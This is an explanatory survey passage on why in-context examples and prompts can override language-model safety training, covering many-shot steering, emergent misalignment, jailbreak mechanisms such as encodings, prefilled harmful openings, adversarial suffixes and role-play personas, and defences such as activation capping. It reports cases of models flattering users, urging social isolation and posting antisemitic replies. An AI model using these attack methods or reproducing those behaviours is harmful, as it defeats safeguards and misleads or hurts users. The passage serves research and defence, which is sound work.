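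The discount changes how much effect further training has. Suppose α is 0.5, so that the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, and γ is 1, using natural logarithms. Reaching even odds then takes about 85 examples from starting odds of 1 to 10,000, and about 133 from 1 to 100,000. With the discount, cutting the starting odds tenfold adds about 48 examples instead of three or four, although a long enough context still overcomes the cut.

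The formula predicts that the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply near even odds, and then levelling off. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues tested this with five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality. Three covered psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and two covered nihilistic views of morality and life. They tried 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random selections of examples for each combination. They did most of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated it on Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

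The curves had the predicted shape. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the models' behaviour was 0.97 or 0.98 on all four models, where 1 is a perfect linear match. For the three smaller models, the predicted turning points also correlated with the observed ones (0.91 to 0.97). Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personality after only a few examples, sooner than the smaller models did.

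These correlations are impressive but need careful interpretation. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it, but they did not leave out whole personalities. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill gaps in a known pattern, but not that it can predict how many examples a new behaviour would need. The formula was also fitted to averages over many selections of examples, and one particular context may behave quite differently. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the models already showed readily, such as an interest in science. Under very strong steering, the pattern broke down and the models' answers became no better than chance.

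### Narrow examples with broad effects

In the experiments described so far, the model continued the behaviour shown in the examples. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, found that examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers had previously seen this "emergent misalignment" after fine-tuning, but Afonin and colleagues produced it through context alone. They explain it as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context, and they found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

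In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on newer models. Each context contained either eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, or eight false claims. They then asked the models 64 questions, mostly on other subjects, and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30.

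Researchers presented the same text either as answers an assistant had already given or as documents written by someone else.

| Model and examples | Misaligned, shown as an assistant's answers | Misaligned, shown as documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, money | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1, money | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
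| Grok 4.1, false claims | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5, false claims | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5, money | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, money or false claims | 0% | 0% | 32 |

One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After reading reckless advice written as an assistant's answers, Gemini told the person to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. After reading the same advice written as documents, it said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases. When the researchers removed every question connected to money, physical risk, health or crime, Gemini's rates stayed at 28.6% and 31.4%, so the effect spread beyond the subject of the examples. Human raters who did not know which condition an answer came from confirmed the difference between the two presentations.

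The Bayesian account can explain both findings. Someone who is reckless in general is likely to give reckless financial advice, so examples of such advice raise the probability that the character answering would also give bad advice about friendship. An article containing the same advice is much weaker evidence about that character. But Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following would produce a similar result. If a model treats earlier answers as a pattern to copy, bad answers will lead to more bad answers without the model inferring anything about character.

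In another test on Gemini, user messages produced misaligned answers between 40% and 56% of the time. When the researchers added a system prompt that marked the examples as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero in all four conditions, with 105 answers in each. They did not test prompts adapted to get around this protection, so it may not hold up against a determined attacker.

Adding examples didn't always make misaligned answers more common. With financial advice, about 40% of Gemini's coherent answers were misaligned after two, four or eight examples, but only 27% after 16 and 8% after 64. With false claims, the rate rose from 3% after two examples to 16% after four, then stayed between 9% and 17%. Bigelow's formula can't produce a falling curve, because in it every example adds evidence in the same direction.

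Refusals became more common in the longer contexts. A model might treat a few reckless answers as a pattern to continue and 64 of them as a sign of an attack. A supporter of the Bayesian account could add an attack as a third hypothesis that becomes more probable with more examples, but someone who can add a hypothesis after seeing the data can explain almost any curve. The decline may also have a simpler cause, since the team used only one set of examples for this test and the later ones may have been less effective than the first few.

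### Whether the model computes anything Bayesian

A formula can describe a model's answers without describing how the model produces them. S-shaped curves are common, and Bigelow's formula has the same form as logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predicts yes-or-no outcomes without reference to beliefs. The discount α also corrects the simplest Bayesian model, in which independent examples would all count equally. It can reasonably be defended because later examples often repeat what earlier ones showed, but the researchers introduced it to match the power laws that others had observed.

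Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with three non-Bayesian ones. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion weights, each formula's average error was between 16.0% and 16.8% of the average probability, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. On the toy models, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. They concluded that the models' behaviour is consistent with Bayesian learning, but did not claim to have proved that the models learn this way.

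Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea more directly. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and estimates the chance of heads on the next toss. If it first invents more tosses and then estimates the chance, its estimate should be the same on average, because the invented tosses contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian learner that treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant must have it.

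The researchers tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models, up to GPT-4. Most models passed when they invented 25 tosses, although GPT-4 sometimes failed, and failures became more frequent with 100 tosses. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records written in words. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as they read more data.

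Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence is strong against exact Bayesian inference but weaker against approximate inference. Small errors build up when a model reads its own output, and the researchers tried to allow for this by keeping the sequences short and removing outliers. They also used only simple artificial data. A model that handles coin tosses badly might still be roughly Bayesian when it infers a writer's character, which it practised far more in pretraining.

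On ordinary tasks, Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling the examples changed some of the model's answers, though less often in long contexts than in short ones. Grouping 1,169 examples by label reduced accuracy by 25.7 percentage points. Order should not matter to a learner that treats the examples as independent, and Bigelow's formula contains only their number. The Bayesian account is therefore best read as an approximate description of what models do on average. It explains why small changes in the context can have large effects, but it does not show that the model contains anything like a prior or a running total of evidence.

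Most of this evidence also comes from old models, as Bertsch, Arora, Bigelow and Falck all used models released by 2024. Of these experiments, only the one by Liu, Wang and colleagues used models from 2026. It reproduced the broad effect of narrow examples clearly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 and weakly on Kimi K2.5.

The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 are encouraging but come from a small test with eight examples. In the worked example, the unscrupulous character has a probability of 2.5% after eight examples. If a model gave a misaligned answer that often, 32 independent answers would contain none about 44% of the time, yet six more examples would make the character the more probable hypothesis. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave several older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families 64 or 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent instead of adopting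 the reckless pattern. This longer test didn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so it can't show whether those models would adopt the pattern if they read more examples.

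## Why text can override safety training

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse. The Bayesian account describes how much evidence in the context is needed to shift a model's behaviour, but it does not explain what safety training leaves unchanged or why one message without any examples can be enough. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations that differ on which prompts should work and what further training should stop them.

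### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two faults in training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, a user can add harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave no natural place for a refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form, such as a code, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

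If jailbreaks work because objectives compete, a jailbreak should stop working when someone replaces its instructions with similar ones that allow a refusal. If they work because safety training covers too little, prompts in unusual forms should work only on models that can read them, and training a model against one family of prompts should leave it vulnerable to other families.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of prompting GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, including asking directly. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming and labelled the answers by hand. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

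The results for competing objectives were mixed. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests when instructions ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and reversing those instructions cut the rate to zero. Instructions to begin the answer with an eager opening succeeded on 22%, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting, but that difference is only five requests and could be due to chance. The eager opening never worked on Claude.

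The evidence for mismatched generalisation is stronger. Requests written in a common text encoding succeeded 34% of the time with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude, but only 3% with GPT-3.5, which mostly failed to read them. GPT-4 therefore had a weakness that the less capable GPT-3.5 lacked, even though it was better at resisting role play. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Three of the four popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. Yet at least one of the other methods succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues then tried the three leading methods on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one method worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

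These experiments show that the two ideas help find jailbreaks, but they provide weaker evidence about why jailbreaks work. The researchers could not inspect the companies' training data, and some attacks fit both explanations. For example, writing the request in code helped, but so did asking for the answer in code, perhaps because a reply that begins in code seldom turns into a refusal. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two ideas as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, based on attacks that a model resists individually but not in combination.

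Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. A standard training method of the time rewarded good answers but penalised the model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour, so the conflict was built into the training objective. Larger models can also process more kinds of text, so safety training has more to cover. Classifiers outside the model have a similar limit because they can't block requests written in a code they can't decode.

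### The first few words of an answer

Refusals usually begin with one of a few standard phrases. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had changed these openings far more than anything after them, a pattern it calls shallow safety alignment.

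They compared each chat model with the base model it came from. Both models read the same harmful request and the same first part of a harmful answer, and the researchers measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(token) · log[P(token)/Q(token)]

P is the chat model's probability for a token, Q is the base model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. If only two tokens can start an answer, and the chat model gives the one that opens a refusal 90% while the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. If there are again two possible tokens later in the answer, and the chat model gives one of them 60% while the base model gives it 55%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

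For the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower afterwards. A simple product explains why such a model can still look safe:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Suppose training lowers the probability of an answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.8. The probability of the whole answer then falls from 40% to 0.08%. But if something in the context makes the model produce the first token, the rest still follows 80% of the time.

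Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the opening words of models' responses. When they made the base models begin with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. When the researchers gave Llama 2 Chat the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none without them.

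The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers for training don't start explaining how to commit a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own responses, but a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

The proposed remedy was to supply that practice. The researchers wrote 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. During further training, the model saw no harmful opening half of the time, and between 1 and 100 tokens of one the other half. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness. Then they repeated three kinds of attack, with these success rates:

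| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-generated suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computer-generated suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

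The model lost little usefulness. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

Shallow alignment explains the sampling results well, since one unlucky draw can remove a refusal that depends on its first few tokens. It explains the suffixes less completely, which are strings of characters that an algorithm adjusts until the model is likely to begin by agreeing. The suffixes still worked on nearly a fifth of requests after the extra training. Either 256 examples were too few, or the suffixes also affect more than the opening of the response.

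### How refusal appears inside a model

A model represents each token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list, and researchers can measure its strength. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, one direction largely controlled whether the model refused. Suppressing it made the models answer many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga, which one model declined because yoga could be dangerous.

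Users can't change activations directly, but Arditi and colleagues also showed that text alone can have a similar effect. They tested 128 harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B with no suffix, with a computer-generated suffix that jailbroke the model, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction was strong with no suffix and with the random one, but the jailbreak suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the model that contribute most to this direction normally draw on the words of the request, but with the jailbreak suffix they drew on the suffix instead. The experiment covered only one jailbreak suffix on one very small model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

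Arditi and colleagues were unsure whether their direction stood for refusal or for something like danger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmfulness and refusal separately in three small open models. At the last word of the user's request, the activations mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and by the end of the formatting that follows, they mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

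To check that these signals affect the output, the researchers asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness signal tended to change the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal signal left it at no. They also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

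A model can therefore have the information that a request is harmful and still answer it. This fits competing objectives as an explanation, since a prompt's instructions may outweigh the model's training to refuse without hiding the harm. It doesn't rule out mismatched generalisation, because a model may have learned to recognise harm across a wide range of text in pretraining but to refuse it in only a narrow range. The finding is mainly evidence against the simplest explanation, that jailbreaks always work by making the model classify a harmful request as harmless.

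Zhao and colleagues used the finding to build a defence called Latent Guard, which reads the harmfulness signal directly and flags a request even when the model would have answered it. It performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained for this purpose. It still worked after the researchers fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) found that the two signals diverge in some layers of the model and proposes training that links them.

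Later work also complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Strengthening any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Arditi's result still matters to developers in practice, because a small part of the activations has a large influence on whether the model refuses.

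### The chatbot as a character

Developers train a model to imitate a helpful assistant, and refusal is one of that assistant's habits. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The text before the conversation describes a polite, knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues as such a character would. Each new message adds to the description, so a user can steer the model into a different character, deliberately or by accident. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users and declared its love for others in February 2023. Both behaviours fit characters that are familiar from the stories models train on, the rogue computer and the rejected lover.

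A model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When the player asks a chatbot to reveal the object it claims to have thought of, regenerating the reply can produce a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They argue that the same is true of character, so many characters remain possible at any moment, much as several hypotheses do on the Bayesian account. A jailbreak therefore shows only that the model can produce an unpleasant character, as one would expect after training on so much human writing, and not that this character is the model's true self.

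This explains the role-play prompts better than any other explanation in this section. The DAN prompt described a character who would answer, and the model continued the description. This also explains Shen and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 sometimes declined ordinary tasks that did not suit the role a jailbreak had given it.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, so they say little about how firmly post-training fixes the assistant's character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend their account in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Part of their evidence is behaviour that probably nobody trained on purpose. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing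 a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

The idea that jailbreaks work by calling up a character is certainly incomplete. Requests in code and suffixes of meaningless symbols can work, though neither describes a character. Claude v1.3, and GPT-3.5 after its November 2023 update, refused even a harmless question when it came with a role-play jailbreak, although the character in the prompt would have had no reason to refuse. The idea can also be made to fit almost any result afterwards, since one can always suppose that the prompt called up a suitable character. To test it, researchers need to measure which character a model is playing without relying on the answer they want to explain.

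### Measuring the distance from the assistant

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, introduced one way to find a character trait in a model's activations. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain description of the trait, collects responses with and without it, and takes the difference between their average activations. Developers can then use this difference to monitor a trait such as flattery while a model runs, or to reduce it. They can also use the method to detect whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character.

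Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the approach to whole characters. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five descriptions of every role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant lay close to the evaluators' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the assistant's average activations and the average for the other roles.

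The results on jailbreaks fit the role-play view. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis lowered these rates substantially. In most cases the model still discussed the subject but gave harmless advice.

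A model can also leave the assistant role without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models mostly stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation with a user in emotional distress, Qwen encouraged the user's withdrawal from other people.

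The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, so length alone doesn't explain this movement. After one jailbreak made Qwen play a dealer in insider information, a series of ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the assistant role, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time. Earlier messages matter indirectly, because they influence what the user writes next.

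Other researchers think length has an effect of its own. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who saw models depart from their instructions within eight rounds and suggested that the system prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. Li's team studied characters assigned by a system prompt, which may fade differently from one that post-training built into the weights. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models from ten organisations through coding sessions much longer than Lu's. Some drifted almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mostly in tone and in how the models described themselves, which does not by itself show that their refusals weakened.

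Distance from the assistant makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't determine them. When Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

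The researchers also built a defence, called activation capping, which keeps the model from moving too far along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position on that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the rule leaves a position of 12 unchanged and raises a position of 7 by 3. With the best settings, the rule cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. A jailbreak that works 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time after a 60% cut, so capping would need other defences alongside it. Lu and colleagues used simulated users and did not test leading commercial models or models that reason at length before answering.

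### What newer training has changed

The clearest improvement from newer training is that its effect reaches further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with a standard method that teaches a model to prefer good answers to bad ones. It measured how much each method lowered the probability of the tokens in 200 unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the average reduction across three models was 9.0 with staged training, up from 3.3 with the standard method. Staged training also made the models better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer.

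Shallow alignment best explains this improvement, because it predicted both where the weakness would be and what kind of training would reduce it. Competing objectives can also explain part of it. After a model has been trained on many answers that begin with harmful content and end in a refusal, refusing partway through becomes a more likely continuation, so pretraining works less strongly against it.

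*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that developers need not teach all of this from scratch. Its experiments inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The model's activations at those markers clearly indicated that the text was harmful, and the signal grew stronger the longer the answer had gone on. A defence can use that signal to stop the answer. This agrees with Zhao's finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate, and implies that at least part of what is missing is a connection between the two.

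Deeper training helps less with mismatched generalisation. A model that has learned to recover from harmful openings in plain English may still fail on a form of text that its safety training never included. The November 2023 update made GPT-3.5 refuse well-known jailbreaks, but modestly rewording the strongest one restored much of its effect. Once developers know about a new form, they can add it to the training data. This improves results on that form but does not show how the model will handle the next one.

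Commercial models have become harder to jailbreak, but companies have added classifiers and monitoring over the same period. To measure how much of the improvement comes from training, a tester would need access to the same model with those safeguards switched off.

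## The same behaviour set by prompt and by training

Developers normally use prompts and training together for the same ends, whereas a jailbreak uses a prompt to counteract a model's training. In 2025, two companies released changes that made their chatbots behave badly, and both had to undo them. One company had made its change mainly through a prompt and the other mainly through training.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

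Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Users of the social network X can mention its account in a post and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025, these replies included antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. Over the weekend of 4 July, it edited the system prompt that it publishes. The new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025), and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI also updated some of the software around the model. The company's statement, given in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, blames this update for accidentally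 bringing back a set of outdated instructions.

xAI noticed the replies the next morning and looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the three lines it identified. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the instructions led Grok to mirror the posts it was answering, even extremist ones.

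The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. These repairs were all to the software and text around the model.

Only xAI could run the ablations, so outsiders cannot check which lines mattered. The edits of the previous weekend may also have contributed, since the published line about political incorrectness resembles one of the three lines xAI blamed. Maginative reported that Musk also blamed the underlying model, writing on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two explanations are compatible, because instructions to match a tone do more damage in a model that readily produces the content that goes with that tone.

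A week later, xAI edited the prompts of a newer model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) describes one edit that told the model not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, to stop Grok giving its surname as Hitler. This suggests that Grok 4 had found the name on the web. If so, deleting the faulty instructions did not end their influence, because a search could bring text about the incident into the model's context.

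### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, changed the model's weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

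OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's flattery, which none of them measured. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

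Training may not have been the only cause of the flattery. After the first fix, Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the fix, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair and gives no measurements of flattery after each step, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the prompt and how much from the weights.

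| | Grok, July 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main change | outdated instructions in the context | new post-training |
| Where it took effect | Grok's replies on X | ChatGPT |
| When the company recognised the problem | the next morning | about two days after the full release |
| First response | pausing replies after 16 hours | a new system prompt after about three days |
| Main repair | removing the instructions | restoring the earlier weights, about five days after the release began |

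Both changes reached users as soon as the companies released them, although GPT-4o's needed a training run first. How many people each change reached depended on the product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a bad system prompt there could have reached just as many. xAI may have noticed its problem sooner because praise for Hitler is more conspicuous than excessive agreement.

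The clearest difference is that a behaviour is easier to diagnose when it comes from a prompt than when it comes from training. xAI could delete a line, run the same posts again and compare the replies. To test a reward signal this way, OpenAI would have to repeat the training without it, and the company described its own explanation as an early assessment. Other people can also check a prompt if the company publishes it, but nobody can find a bad reward signal by reading a model's weights. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 X users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and that xAI removed it after they pointed it out.

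### A habit that spread beyond its prompt

A later case shows how behaviour trained under one prompt can appear without it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt to instruct the model to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI had also trained the models to play this personality, and the reward signal for it happened to favour metaphors about creatures.

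Responses under the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. As mentions increased during training under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, which suggests that the prompt was not the only cause. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's answers mentioning goblins then became training examples, which reinforced the habit.

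OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 had started training, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. This suppressed the habit in Codex without removing it from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a way for users to remove the instruction.

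### A thousand tokens in place of post-training

Incidents involve several changes at once, so experiments give a cleaner comparison. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to make base models behave like assistants without post-training. Their method, URIAL, places the same 1,011 tokens before every question. These describe a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then give three sample questions with carefully styled answers. In the samples, a user asks about renewable energy, asks the model to play a detective, and asks for help hurting a friend who stole money. The answer to the last request explains what is wrong with it and offers comfort and better suggestions.

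The researchers tested the method on 1,000 questions, 200 of them harmful, and had OpenAI's models score the answers from 1 to 5. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 with its developer's post-training. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 also did slightly better with URIAL than with post-training (4.74 against 4.67), but the 7-billion-weight version did slightly worse (4.33 against 4.47). On the harmful questions, the smaller Llama scored 1.57 for safety with a bare template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight. Its post-trained version scored 5.00. A prompt can therefore produce refusals as well as remove them, although nobody in this test adapted the harmful requests to get past URIAL.

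To explain the result, Lin and colleagues took answers from post-trained models and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token. On average, the token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However" and "cannot". They also differed most near the start of the answer, which Qi and colleagues also found for harmful requests.

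This comparison makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is, because the base model predicts every token from text the post-trained model generated. In an answer of 200 tokens, a 77.7% match leaves about 45 positions where the base model's top choice was a different token, and choosing that token at any of them could have changed the rest of the answer.

### Where the short prompt falls behind

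*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a judge model scores the answers to a question and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Post-trained, first answer | Post-trained, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
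| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The post-trained version had the higher average score for every model the researchers tried. The gap was small for Llama 2 70B, which Lin and colleagues had used, but much larger for Llama 3 and GPT-4. Part of URIAL's success also came from the decoding settings. With temperature 0 and a repetition penalty, the Mistral base model scored 6.52 on first answers without any examples, close to the 6.99 it reached with URIAL.

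Follow-up questions were URIAL's main weakness, probably because each of its examples contains only one question and one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two questions each, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the post-trained version's 7.73. Adding more single-question examples lowered follow-up scores and improved first answers only up to about 10 to 30 examples. On sorting tasks, by contrast, Bertsch and colleagues saw gains continue into the hundreds of examples.

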